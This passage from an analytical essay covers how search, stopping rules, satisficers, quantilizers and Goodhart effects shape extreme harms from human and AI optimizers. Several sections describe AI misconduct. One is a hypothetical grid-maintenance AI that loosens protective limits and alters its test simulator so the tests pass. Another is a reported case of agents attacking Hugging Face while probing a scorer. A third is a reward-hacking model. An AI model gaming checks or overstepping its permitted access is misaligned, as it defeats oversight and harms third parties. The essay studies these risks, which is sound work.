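On average across all the tasks, searching with a faulty verifier was therefore slightly better than not searching. In one group of tasks, safe completion fell from 82% (41 of 50 runs) with 30 candidates to 70% (35 of 50) with 75. Chance could easily produce a drop of this size, and Khattar and colleagues had selected this group because it showed the effect.

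Their evidence on how the errors arise is stronger. They allowed only movements the verifier predicted to be safe, and counted how often the chosen movement was unsafe anyway. This happened in 95 decisions with five candidates and in 161 decisions with 75 candidates. A search can therefore find dangerous actions even though its objective penalises them, because danger that the verifier fails to detect doesn't lower an action's score.

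Tests with few candidates are weak evidence of how well a much larger search will work. Gui and colleagues show that a fault confined to the top 1 in 10,000 options has almost no effect until the searcher compares roughly 10,000 options. A reward model or an attacker's judgement that works well with 32 candidates could fail with a million.

A searcher can also protect itself by selecting less aggressively. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) introduces a selection rule based on pessimism about uncertain scores, and proves that the rule's results don't get worse as the number of candidates rises. Khattar and colleagues found that choosing at random, with better odds for higher scores, raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% for one type of simulation error. A defender who hopes an attacker will search too hard is therefore assuming that the attacker doesn't know about such methods or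 won't notice his choices getting worse.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

Perfect judgement doesn't help if the searcher can't do what it has chosen. A plan with 32 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of working, succeeds only 19% of the time (0.95³²) if one failure ruins the plan.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has published results for an exercise of this length, a simulated attack on a company's computer network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. A newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts the following month, ARY News reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly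 in new AISI tests*.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | AISI result with the same completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | |
| 95% | 19% | |
| 96.3% | 30% | April 2026 |
| 98.4% | 60% | May 2026 |
| 99% | 72% | |

If all steps were equally hard and independent, the failure rate per step would have fallen from 3.7% to 1.6%. In a long plan, a small improvement at each step can therefore double the chance of success. But real steps differ in difficulty, and if the model could retry a step, its reliability on a single try was lower than the table suggests.

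Ten attempts are also too few to measure the improvement well. If nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the newer version would get six or more of them 18% of the time. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a different exercise that no model had completed before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

The completion rates could overstate what the model would achieve in a real attack. The simulated network had no active defenders or security monitoring, as The Decoder noted in *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. By May, AISI was building harder tests with active defences, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

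A searcher that overestimates its own reliability will favour plans that are too complicated. Suppose a 32-step plan would kill 400 people and a five-step plan 150, but either would kill no one if any step failed. At 95% reliability per step, the long plan kills 77 people on average and the short one 116. An attacker who believes each step is 99% reliable expects 290 deaths from the long plan and 143 from the short one, so he chooses the long plan and kills a third fewer people on average than he would have with the short one.

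### What nobody can predict

Some errors of judgement would remain however intelligent the searcher was. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start grow until they determine the outcome. This is why nobody can predict a pinball's path beyond about twelve bounces. According to AI Impacts, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk.

Measuring the ball's position a thousand times more precisely would let you predict only about four more bounces, because 5⁴ is 625 and 5⁵ is 3,125. So in a system like this, a searcher that is far better informed than its rivals may see only slightly further ahead.

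Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve and half of their variance comes from events that nobody can predict. Even if a searcher judges everything else perfectly, the correlation between its estimates and the outcomes is only 0.71. By the correlation formula, the outcome of the best-looking of 1,000 options then averages 2.29 standard deviations above the mean, instead of 3.24. The result is the same for a searcher whose errors are as large as the spread of true values.

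But options differ in how much they depend on chaos, and a searcher can prefer those that depend on it less. An attacker who needs a certain wind can't forecast it months ahead, but he may be able to wait and check the wind on the day. Chaos limits plans that the searcher must fix long in advance much more than plans it can adjust as it goes.

### Testing, feedback and retries

A strong reply to all these difficulties is that a capable searcher can test its plans, correct them when something goes wrong and try again. The reply is especially strong for software, where tests take little effort and a failed attempt may do no harm.

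When judgement is poor, testing the same plans repeatedly works better than thinking of more plans. If the searcher whose errors are three times the spread of true values tests each of its 1,000 plans nine times, and the errors are independent, averaging the results cuts the errors to a third of their size. The chosen plan's true value then rises from 1.02 to 2.29. Using the same 9,000 tests to try 9,000 plans once each would raise it to only 1.21.

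Repeated tests help less when they share a source of error. If half the variance of the error is the same in all nine tests of a plan, the chosen plan is worth only 1.32. Nine computer simulations built on the same wrong assumption may be little better than one, much like the judges that all accepted the same wrong answers. Real-world experiments avoid some shared assumptions, but they help only if the searcher acts on the results, which Aum didn't do after its tests on mice.

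Retries help even more with execution. The next table gives the chance of completing the 32-step plan when each try at a step works 95% of the time.

| What happens after a failed step | Chance of completing the plan |
|---|---|
| The plan is over | 19% |
| Half the time the plan is over, and otherwise the searcher gets one more try | 43% |
| The searcher always gets one more try | 92% |

A searcher that can repeat the whole plan also does well. If each attempt has a 19% chance of success, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 88% of the time. All of these figures assume that the searcher can continue after a failure. Monitoring can therefore be very valuable even if it never prevents the first mistake, because it can stop the searcher from trying again.

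A plan allows only one try if failure alerts the defenders, kills the attacker, or uses up something he can't replace, or if the opportunity won't come again. Such an attacker may even do worse by checking his plan. In Iyengar's data on repairs to real software, an AI agent resolved 32.5% of the issues with a single attempt at each. When a language model had to approve each repair first, the rate fell to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt. Checking can still be worthwhile if a failed attempt is worse than making no attempt.

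Even a plan with only one real attempt usually has parts the searcher can practise. Suppose rehearsal makes 31 of a plan's 32 steps 99.9% reliable. The remaining step has a 50% chance of working, and nobody can rehearse it without revealing the plan. The plan then has a 48% chance of working, and further practice on the other steps can raise this to 50% at most.

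## When does a searcher stop looking?

A searcher that judges its options perfectly and can carry out any of them may still miss the option it would rank highest if it stops looking too soon. The argument's fourth premise was that the searcher keeps looking until it finds the best option or one close to it. Most people don't choose this way. Someone who needs a flat, for example, sees a few and takes one that is good enough, without finding out whether there was a better one nearby.

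The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that satisficing, or taking the first good-enough option, can be a rational way to choose. As Lieder and Griffiths (2020) explain in *Resource-rational analysis*, Simon thought that a decision rule should suit both the environment and the limits of the mind that uses it. In their example, someone who wants to win at least $5 can choose among seven gambles. The second always pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so they may take it without looking at the other five. In 1961 another economist, George Stigler, described search as a trade-off between the money shoppers might save by checking more prices and the time it takes to check them.

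Simon's rule needs a figure for "good enough", and we can get one by comparing costs and benefits as Stigler did.

### How good is good enough?

Suppose each look at a new option subtracts c from the value the searcher ends up with, and options are independent draws from a distribution the searcher knows. If the best option so far is worth z, a new option worth X improves on it by X − z when X is larger, and by nothing otherwise. The expected improvement from one more look is therefore E[max(X − z, 0)], where E means the average.

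This gain shrinks as z rises, so at some value of z it equals c. The searcher should keep looking while its best option is below that threshold and stop once its best option is above it. Planning several looks ahead doesn't change this rule, because the best option in hand never gets worse. If the gain from another look is less than c now, it will still be less than c later.

| Distribution of options | Expected gain from one more look | Threshold at c = 0.01 | Average number of looks | Threshold at c = 0.0001 | Average number of looks |
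|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | (1 − z)²/2 | 0.86 | 7 | 0.99 | 71 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | e^(−z) | 4.6 | 100 | 9.2 | 10,000 |
| Pareto with minimum 1 and a = 2 | 1/z | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 million |

The searcher accepts a random draw from the options above the threshold, so the accepted option is usually better than the threshold. When the cost of each look falls by a factor of 100, the average value of the accepted option rises from 0.93 to 0.99 in the uniform case, from 5.6 to 10.2 in the exponential case, and from 200 to 20,000 in the Pareto case. A lower search cost therefore raises the average most when the tail is heavy.

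A searcher that follows this rule gains z on average, after subtracting c for each look. It would gain less if it fixed the number of options in advance, as the best-of-n searcher does, because it would keep looking after a lucky early find and give up after an unlucky run. In the exponential case with c = 0.01, the best fixed number is 100, which gives an average net gain of 4.2 instead of 4.6. In the Pareto case, it is about 7,850, which gives 79 instead of 100. Someone who takes the first good-enough option may therefore search more efficiently than someone who always compares a hundred.

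These thresholds assume that the searcher values an outcome in proportion to its size. Suppose instead that an attacker values every doubling of the death toll equally, so that going from 10 deaths to 20 matters as much to him as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If his value is the natural logarithm of the toll, his thresholds in the Pareto case are only 7 deaths at c = 0.01 and 71 at c = 0.0001. Lowering c still makes him more dangerous, but this hundredfold drop raises his threshold tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

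The main drawback of looking may also be the risk of getting caught, which is one reason some plotters keep their planning short. Suppose each look carries a probability d of capture, which ends the search and leaves the attacker with nothing. He should accept any plan worth at least z, where z equals (1 − d) times the average of the better of z and a new draw. In the Pareto case, that average is z + 1/z, so the threshold is √((1 − d)/d). This is about 10 when the risk is 1% per look and 100 when it is 0.01%. Making each look a hundred times safer raises the threshold only tenfold, because an attacker who already has a good plan loses more if the police catch him. At this threshold, each look is as likely to end in capture as in a plan he accepts, so half of such attackers are caught before they act.

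Deadlines lower the threshold too. In the exponential case with c = 0.01, suppose the searcher must take each option at once or lose it. Without a deadline, it should wait for an option worth at least 4.6. With ten more looks left, it should accept anything worth at least 2.5, and with one more look left, anything worth at least 0.99. Similarly, an attacker who expects a police raid soon should accept plans that he would have rejected before he expected it.

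### When thinking takes time

Calculating the ideal threshold takes effort as well, and a searcher could spend longer on the calculation than it saves. Lieder and Griffiths deal with this by counting the cost of thinking. Their method, resource-rational analysis, asks which mental shortcut has the highest value of

E[value of the result] − E[cost of the time and mental resources used],

choosing only from shortcuts that a human brain can carry out. Stigler's shopper would have to solve the problem on the spot, whereas Lieder and Griffiths suggest that evolution, learning and childhood development have already solved most such problems for us. This is plausible for choosing fruit or crossing a road. It gives little reason to expect good stopping rules from someone planning a kind of attack that nobody has tried.

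People seem to stop sensibly in some laboratory tasks. In planning experiments that Lieder and Griffiths review, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and decision time, though their steps matched the ideal strategy only about 55% of the time. The analysis also correctly predicted that people lower their standards as they gather more information.

Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that Lieder and Griffiths sometimes move from recommending a method to claiming that people are resource-rational. They do say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. But the distinction matters for anyone who tries to infer an attacker's abilities from how little he searched, because we can make almost any early stop look rational if we are free to choose how heavily to weigh the time and effort of thinking.

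Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, calculate how much thinking is worthwhile for an agent choosing between two actions, one of which is right. The agent imagines possible states of the world, drawing each with the probability it assigns to that state, and takes the action that is right in most of them. Vul and colleagues assume that the better action's probability of being right is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%. The first imagined state then improves the agent's accuracy more than all later ones combined: the agent is right 50% of the time if it guesses blindly, 66.7% with one state, 70% with three, 71.4% with five, and 75% with unlimited thought.

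If each action takes ten seconds and each imagined case takes one, an agent that imagines one case before acting makes 3.6 right choices a minute. Guessing blindly gives 3.0, and imagining three cases gives 3.2. Vul and colleagues find that one case is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as imagining a case, provided that a wrong choice loses as much as a right one gains. If wrong choices lose nothing, their formula implies that blind guessing is best until acting takes three times as long as imagining a case (their text says twice as long). Imagining more cases helps when there are more alternatives and thinking is quick. With up to 32 alternatives, the best number of cases reached 75.

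People also appear to think harder when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues compared 25 earlier experiments and found a correlation of 0.61 between the stakes and the estimated number of cases participants considered, both on logarithmic scales. The experiments differed in many other ways, so this is moderate evidence at best.

Two features of the model limit how well it applies to searches for extreme outcomes. Its agent has many decisions to make and uses the time it saves on the next one, but an attacker who expects to carry out only one attack has no next decision. The model also has only two payoffs, right and wrong. Vul and colleagues point out that someone who imagines only a few cases can miss a rare disaster. Their example is Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers. A player who imagines a single spin overlooks the bullet five times out of six, and one who imagines three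 spins still overlooks it 58% of the time. They suggest that people might avoid this problem by deliberately imagining extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants.

### Does a low bar make a searcher safe?

An AI system that aims for "good enough" instead of the maximum can still produce extreme outcomes, because a low bar doesn't exclude extreme options. In the original list of ten, an agent that accepts any plan causing at least three deaths will accept the plans that kill 3, 5, 20 and 400. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds while searching in random order, it causes 107 deaths on average. An agent that picks at random from all ten causes 43.2, because its choices include the six mild plans that the first agent rejects.

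The bar might not measure harm. Suppose we ask an AI system to earn at least $1,000. Earning a million dollars by crashing a market clears this bar just as selling an old car does. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from an AI safety research institute, mentions the further worry that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do the work, because maximizing is a very effective way to clear a bar.

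The power-seeking theorems give a more general reason for doubt. They concern agents that choose between outcomes based only on how well each scores on their objective, and they compare the objectives produced by swapping scores between outcomes. Suppose an agent can either stay where it is or take control of a factory, which lets it produce either of two other outcomes. The three outcomes score 10, 3 and 1 in some order, and the agent picks at random from those that score at least 5. Only one outcome passes, and in four of the six possible orders it is one that needs the factory. If we lower the threshold to 2, two outcomes pass, and the agent still chooses a factory outcome two-thirds of the time on average over the six orders. If a million outcomes needed the factory, nearly every order would lead the agent to take control of it.

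The example shows that accepting lower scores needn't reduce a searcher's tendency to seek power, but it is weaker evidence about real systems. It counts all six orders equally, and designers don't assign scores at random. If we know that the objective penalizes taking the factory, most of the six orders are irrelevant. The argument also requires a symmetry between the outcomes that require power and those that don't, so that their scores can be swapped. Most real situations have this symmetry only roughly, if at all.

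Another objection is that a satisficer need not pick at random from every acceptable outcome, as the one in the example does. Simon's satisficer takes the first acceptable outcome it finds. A person who needs $1,000 thinks of selling the car long before thinking of crashing a market. If a searcher considers ordinary plans first and one of them is good enough, it never reaches the strange ones, however many there are. In that case a low target protects against strange plans, but the protection disappears when the target is more than ordinary plans can achieve, such as a billion dollars by Friday.

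A low bar therefore makes a searcher safer only if it considers safe options first. An AI system may not consider plans in the order a person would, so its designers would have to build in that order or something with the same effect.

### Choosing at random from the top

The quantilizer, which the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 workshop paper, builds in a preference for ordinary actions. It needs a base distribution that we trust, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. A q-quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks from the best tenth.

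The quantilizer's safety guarantee takes three steps to derive.

1. Actions outside the top fraction q have probability zero. Those inside keep their base probability divided by q, so that the probabilities add up to 1.
2. No action is therefore more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution.
3. If every action has a cost of zero or more, multiplying each cost by its probability and adding up gives an expected cost of at most 1/q times the base distribution's.

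A 0.1-quantilizer therefore does at most 10 times the usual expected harm, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. If a trusted person would do something disastrous once in a million decisions, a 0.01-quantilizer would do it at most once in 10,000. A maximizer would do it every time if it scored highest. The bound holds even if nobody has worked out what the harms are.

Quantilizers also get the most utility that such a guarantee allows. An agent that made some action more than 1/q times as likely as usual would break the guarantee if all the harm came from that action. So every action has a maximum probability, and an agent gets the most utility by giving the highest-scoring actions their maximum until the probabilities add up to 1, as a quantilizer does.

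A commenter in *Explained simply quantilizers* notes that drawing n actions and taking the best is simpler than using a quantilizer and almost as good. The rank u of the best draw has density n·u^(n−1), which is never above n. Taking the best of 100 random options therefore makes any outcome at most 100 times as likely as it would be with a single random draw, and the expected harm at most 100 times as large, whatever the shape of the tail. A 0.01-quantilizer has the same bound and a slightly better average rank, 99.5% compared with 99.0%.

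The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and a base that gives a catastrophic plan a one-in-ten chance is a very poor one. If the base is the original ten options, each equally likely, and the objective is deaths, the average is 43.2 deaths, so a 0.1-quantilizer may cause up to 432. It always chooses the plan that kills 400.

*When to use quantilization* explains why human behaviour is used as the base. People who write down an objective may forget some possible failures, but they should remember to include the mistakes they often make themselves. Unforeseen costs should therefore be rare in human behaviour. The derivation also requires that costs are never negative. If an action's unforeseen effects could be either hugely good or hugely bad, the two might cancel out under the base distribution, leaving an average cost of zero. A hundred times that average would still be zero,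 even though the action could do great harm.

Ordinary behaviour also limits what a quantilizer can achieve. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a system that imitates a good person and draws only one sample. It is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because people rarely do either. Taking the best of more samples makes both more likely. If a useful achievement and a disaster are equally rare under the base distribution, the bound lets both become more likely by the same factor.

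Taylor showed that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, according to MIRI. A simple calculation suggests one way repeated choices cause trouble. Suppose a disaster needs ten particular steps in a row, and a trusted person would take each with probability 10%, given the earlier ones. The person would complete the sequence with probability one in 10 billion. But if each step scores highest when its turn comes, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses one step at a time is certain to take all ten and cause the disaster. If it had ranked complete ten-step plans and chosen once, the probability of disaster would have been at most one in a billion.

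### Improving one step at a time

Many searchers start with one plan and repeatedly improve it. A hill climber compares its current plan with all the slightly different ones, moves to the best of them, and stops when no small change helps. It has then reached a local optimum, which may be far worse than the best plan overall.

Suppose a plan consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, which makes 1,048,576 possible plans. If each choice adds to the plan's value independently of the others, a searcher can start with any plan, change each choice in turn, and keep the changes that help. This finds the best plan after examining 21 plans, while a random search would examine about half a million on average.

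Now suppose the plans' values are unrelated, so changing one choice produces a new value. Each plan has 20 neighbours and beats them all with probability 1/21, so about 50,000 of the plans are local optima. The hill climber typically gets stuck after about two moves, having examined roughly 50 plans, and its result is about as good as the best of 50 randomly chosen plans. Making small improvements therefore works extremely well for some problems and barely at all for others. We can't tell which kind of problem a searcher faces from the number of options it has compared.

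Worse plans that lie between a searcher's current plan and a better one can also protect people, if the searcher learns by doing. Suppose a clerk steals slightly more each month, thefts above $10,000 trigger an audit, and only a theft of $50 million would pay for a successful escape. If he learns only from small increases, he will stop near $10,000 or go to prison. A clerk who works out the whole plan on paper can skip the thefts in between. Searchers that plan can reach the better plan without trying the worse ones first, provided that their model of the better plan is accurate.

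A searcher can escape a local optimum with little effort by starting again from another plan, changing several choices at once, or sometimes accepting a worse plan, as simulated annealing does. None of these methods guarantees the best plan, but they make it risky to assume that a searcher will stay stuck where it first stopped. Even if one group only refines a single idea, as al-Qaida seems to have done, a rival that starts from another idea could end up with a very different attack.

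### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem seems to limit every searcher. Under the theorem, any two search methods that never examine an option twice do equally well after the same number of looks, on average over all possible ways of assigning values to a finite list of options.

When all assignments of values to options are equally likely, the values a searcher has seen carry no information about the rest, so no way of choosing the next option is better than another. For example, if there are three options, each worth 0 or 1, there are eight possible assignments. A searcher that examines any two options finds at least one 1 in six of the eight, even if its second choice depends on what it saw first.

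Looking at more options still helps under the theorem. A searcher that examines only one of the three options finds a 1 in only four of the eight assignments, and a second look finds one in more of them. The theorem also allows some searchers to do better than others on the problems they actually meet. Nearly all possible assignments are patternless, like the second version of the 20-choice problem, but real problems usually have patterns. For example, a bridge design that is safe with 40 bolts is probably safe with 41.

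The theorem does imply that a method which beats random search on some problems must lose to it on others. Suppose a plan's score is its number of yeses, except that the plan with 20 noes scores highest. From all but 21 of the million starting points, the hill climber ends up at 20 yeses and misses the best plan however long it searches, while a random searcher finds it given enough time.

The theorem therefore isn't evidence that a more capable AI system couldn't find much more harmful plans than people do. Both search the same world, and a system that has learned more of the world's patterns can search it better. But a system that searches very well in one area, such as software, may rely on patterns that don't hold in another, so its record there is only weak evidence of how well it would plan physical attacks.

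## How much harm follows when harm is not the goal?

An agent can compare every option and perfectly carry out the one it ranks highest, yet harm nobody. Most agents rank options by something other than harm, such as money, speed or a test score. How much harm they do then depends on how harmful their top-ranked options happen to be.

### A weak correlation

Suppose harm and the objective are jointly normal across the options, meaning that both follow bell curves and their correlation, r, fully describes the link between them. Among n options, the one that scores highest on the objective has a score that averages m standard deviations above the mean score, and its harm averages r × m standard deviations above the mean harm. With a million options, m is 4.86. The same formula describes how errors in estimating options weaken a search.

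| Correlation between objective and harm | Average harm of the chosen option, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance that its harm exceeds 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.86 | practically certain |
| 0.5 | 2.43 | 26% |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 1.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.13% |
| −0.2 | −0.97 | 0.003% |

If the correlation between harm and the searcher's standard is 0.2, the chosen option is one in a million by that standard, but about one option in six does at least as much harm as the chosen option does on average. If the correlation is zero, the chosen option is as harmful as a typical draw.

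Even if a searcher's goal correlates only weakly with harm, at 0.2, its choice is 14 times as likely as a random pick to cause a rare disaster, meaning harm more than 3 standard deviations above the mean. The death toll also depends on how much harm a standard deviation represents. If each one multiplies deaths by ten, the searcher's choice typically kills about nine times as many people as the median option would, while the choice of a searcher that aimed for deaths would kill around 70,000 times as many.

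### Why the extremes rarely coincide

If harm has a correlation of 0.2 with the objective across a million options, the option that scores highest on the objective is also the most harmful in only about one search in 18,000. Lewis (2014), in *Why the tails come apart*, explains that this happens largely because many independent factors affect most outcomes. Here, harm equals 0.2 times the objective plus a remainder independent of the objective. Only three or four of the million options score above 4.5 on the objective, and their remainders are unlikely to be extreme. Some of the others will have extreme remainders, which easily make up for a lower score. Simulations by a commenter on *Why the tails come apart* suggest that the correlation must be above about 0.95 for the same item to top both rankings more than half the time.

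*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies a measure and the goal it stands for, but its formulas apply equally to an objective and harm. If the two are jointly normal, then as selection for the objective gets stricter, average harm keeps rising in proportion to the objective, while the correlation between them among the selected options falls towards zero. A correlation of 0.2 across all options drops to about 0.04 among the top millionth. Someone comparing a few highly successful agents could therefore see almost no link between success and harm, even though such agents do more harm on average than others.

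The highest-scoring option can be much more likely to also be the most harmful if one heavy-tailed factor drives both score and harm. Suppose a developer compares construction projects whose sizes follow a Pareto distribution with a = 2. A project's profit is its size times a profit rate, and the number of people it displaces is its size times a displacement rate. The two rates are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. On a long list, the most profitable project displaces on average 75% as many people as the project that displaces the most, and about 41% of the time they are the same project. These percentages don't fall as the list grows, because only enormous projects reach the top of either ranking.

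Pursuing a well-meant objective can also defeat its purpose if the largest gaps between the measure and the real goal tend to occur where the true value is low. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show that the tail of the gap's distribution determines whether pushing the measure too far is useless or harmful. When a heavy-tailed gap is independent of the goal, as Kwa and colleagues assumed, the chosen option can have only average true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the gap is usually largest where the true value is smallest. In one version, the true value averages 1 across all options, but only about 0.0025 among those that the measure scores above 20.

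### Aim, means, by-product or cost

Statistics alone can't tell us which kind of tail to expect, but the reason why harm and the objective are linked can help.

| What harm is to the searcher | Example | What selection does to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Its aim | A pest controller ranks poisons by how many rats they kill | Pushes it as high as possible |
| A means | A firefighter breaks down a door to reach someone | Accepts as much as the task needs, with no reason to seek more |
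| A by-product of using shared resources | A farm takes river water that fish also need | Raises it for as long as more of the resource is useful |
| A cost | A courier company pays for every parcel it breaks | Lowers it until further care would cost more than it saves |

An optimizer can relate to different harms in different ways. A courier company will try not to damage parcels, but it won't try to keep quiet for the neighbours unless someone makes it pay for noise. An attacker who wants attention may treat deaths as a way to get it, and stop planning for more deaths once he expects enough coverage.

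The by-product case is the easiest to misjudge from past data. If the river carries far more water than the farms use, their yields may have almost no correlation with the number of dead fish. Yet a farm that searches for the highest possible yield may pump the river dry, and nobody could have predicted that from the correlation among ordinary farms.

Harm that is only a means can also grow if training turns the means into an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states: a neutral state worth 0, an unpleasant step worth -1, and a goal with a large reward. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the neutral state and waits a long time for another chance at the unpleasant step. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the wait averages 100 turns, so repeating the cycle earns about 1 per turn. If the agent's objective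 mistakenly values the unpleasant step at 5, the best policy under that objective is to stay there forever, which actually loses 1 per turn, the worst possible result. This depends on the agent being able to reach the goal only rarely but repeat the unpleasant step freely. Similarly, a tutoring program that treated revision as good in itself might keep a student revising and never let her sit the exam.

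### Attributes that the objective leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses harm as a by-product. In its model, the world has L attributes that people value, and more of each is better. A limited resource, such as land or attention, prevents all of them from being high at once. The searcher's objective includes only some of the attributes and rises whenever one of them does.

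They prove that if the searcher settles in a final state, every attribute left out of the objective is at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the searcher could improve its score by reducing that attribute slightly and using the freed resource to raise an attribute in the objective, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. People value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and nothing can fall below zero. The total is 16. A system that counts only revenue and engagement, and raises both equally, first improves the total to 20, when all four are at 5. It then continues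 until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The total is now 14.1, lower than at the start.

This loss is modest because zero isn't a very bad level in the example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two conditions for the loss to have no limit.

- **Worsening trade-offs.** For any level of total value, the achievable states worth at least that much must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are a typical reason.
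- **A low enough minimum.** At least one attribute outside the objective must be able to fall far enough to outweigh everything the searcher gains.

If both hold, optimizing any such partial objective eventually pushes the total below any given level. The model is most useful for predicting the direction of change. Predicting how bad the result would be also requires knowing how low the neglected attributes can fall.

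### Relaxing the assumptions

The proof requires that extra resources are always useful. If a farm can use only 60% of the river's water, it leaves 40% for the fish, however well it is optimized.

It also requires that the optimizer give the neglected attributes no weight. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider an AI agent driven partly by its evaluation and partly by what its designers want. Their model builds on work by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers shift effort towards tasks that employers can measure. Suppose a task has two equally important parts, the evaluation covers only one, and quality grows with the square root of effort. If the evaluation accounts for half of what drives the agent, the agent spends 20% of its effort on the uncovered part, whereas the designers would want 50%. If the evaluation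 accounts for 90%, this falls to 1%. The agent abandons that part only if the first bit of effort there is worth less to it than the last bit spent elsewhere. In this example, an agent that gives even slight weight to the uncovered part therefore avoids the worst result, but may do so only narrowly.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is to require the searcher to leave the neglected attributes exactly as they were, so that any improvement by its own standard is a real improvement. But it is hard to forbid changes to a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second is for people to keep updating the objective, which may fail if the searcher can destroy a lot of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacts. If the searcher never wastes resources, changes the world slowly and doesn't interfere with the updates, people can benefit by repeatedly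 telling it to improve whatever they currently value most.

An objective can also mention everything people value and still be wrong. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) write in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that Neth raised this limitation of the model the same year. They prove that in a world with a finite number of states, none of which people consider perfect, one wrong rating can make an objective catastrophic. In their example, an AI system controls a railway junction with four settings. People rate the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one causes a crash. A system that agrees with the first three ratings but rates the crash at 1 will choose the crash.

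The theorem proves that such an objective exists, but not that it is likely. Suppose one of the four ratings, chosen at random, is wrong, and its value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The system then chooses the crash only 2.5% of the time. The result should worry us more if there are millions of settings and many wrong ratings, since a powerful search tends to pick states whose ratings are much too high.

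### When a typical outcome is a disaster

An optimizer whose objective has nothing to do with harm will do about as much harm as is typical of the outcomes it can bring about. For a very capable optimizer, those outcomes may be far worse than the results of acting at random. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates this with a humanoid robot. If random signals control its joints, it falls over and lies there. A superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary score computed from its camera images would rearrange the world into whatever scored highest, and most arrangements of the world are bad for people.

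Suppose 99% of random sequences of actions leave things roughly as they are, but 99% of the distinct outcomes that a capable agent could produce would be disasters. Acting at random then causes disaster 1% of the time, while pursuing an objective that has zero correlation with harm causes it 99% of the time.

For example, an AI system might maintain a power grid's software, with an objective that rewards few outages and passing simulated safety tests. It could loosen the limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. This would reduce small outages but create the risk of a huge one. If the system made random changes instead, probably none would be accepted. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the optimizer's capabilities by the right amount can lead to a better outcome than the starting point, even with an imperfect objective.

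They argue that a safe objective would have to contain an impractical amount of information about what people want. I'm not convinced this holds as widely as they suggest. Their proof assumes that knowing the value of one outcome, or of one group of similar outcomes, doesn't help you predict the value of the rest, but real preferences have patterns that a system can learn. Also, in their simplest model, if 1% of outcomes are safe and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, an objective that leads to safety 90% of the time needs at least 5.5 million bits of information, which is less than a megabyte. That minimum becomes impractical only if safe outcomes are far rarer or much harder to achieve.

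### Smaller harm or less predictable harm?

During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The damage to Hugging Face therefore appears to have been incidental. Someone who knew only that the agents were trying to get a passing score would have had little reason to expect them to attack another company.

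An agent whose goal is unrelated to harm does less harm on average than one that aims at it, but the amount is harder to predict. If the agent ranks the original ten options by something unrelated to deaths, it does no more harm on average than the random agent, though it may choose the deadliest option by chance. Removing that option helps a great deal, because the agent has no reason to seek out another equally deadly one.

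This reassurance is much weaker when the harm comes from using a shared resource. If inspectors block one of the farm's pumps, the farm has a reason to install another. The fish die just as they would if the farmer hated them, and this is fairly predictable to anyone who knows that the farm can always use more water. So an agent's lack of hostility toward us isn't very reassuring by itself. We also need to know what it would use, whether it would ever have enough, and whether the damage would also hurt it.

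## What would better search do to the casualty record?

Death tolls from past attacks, the obvious basis for estimating how deadly future attacks could be, reflect the choices and abilities of the attackers. Someone who compares more options, or carries them out better, will cause different death tolls. Estimating how different requires a description of the casualty record and some account of what produced it.

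### Forty years of deadly attacks

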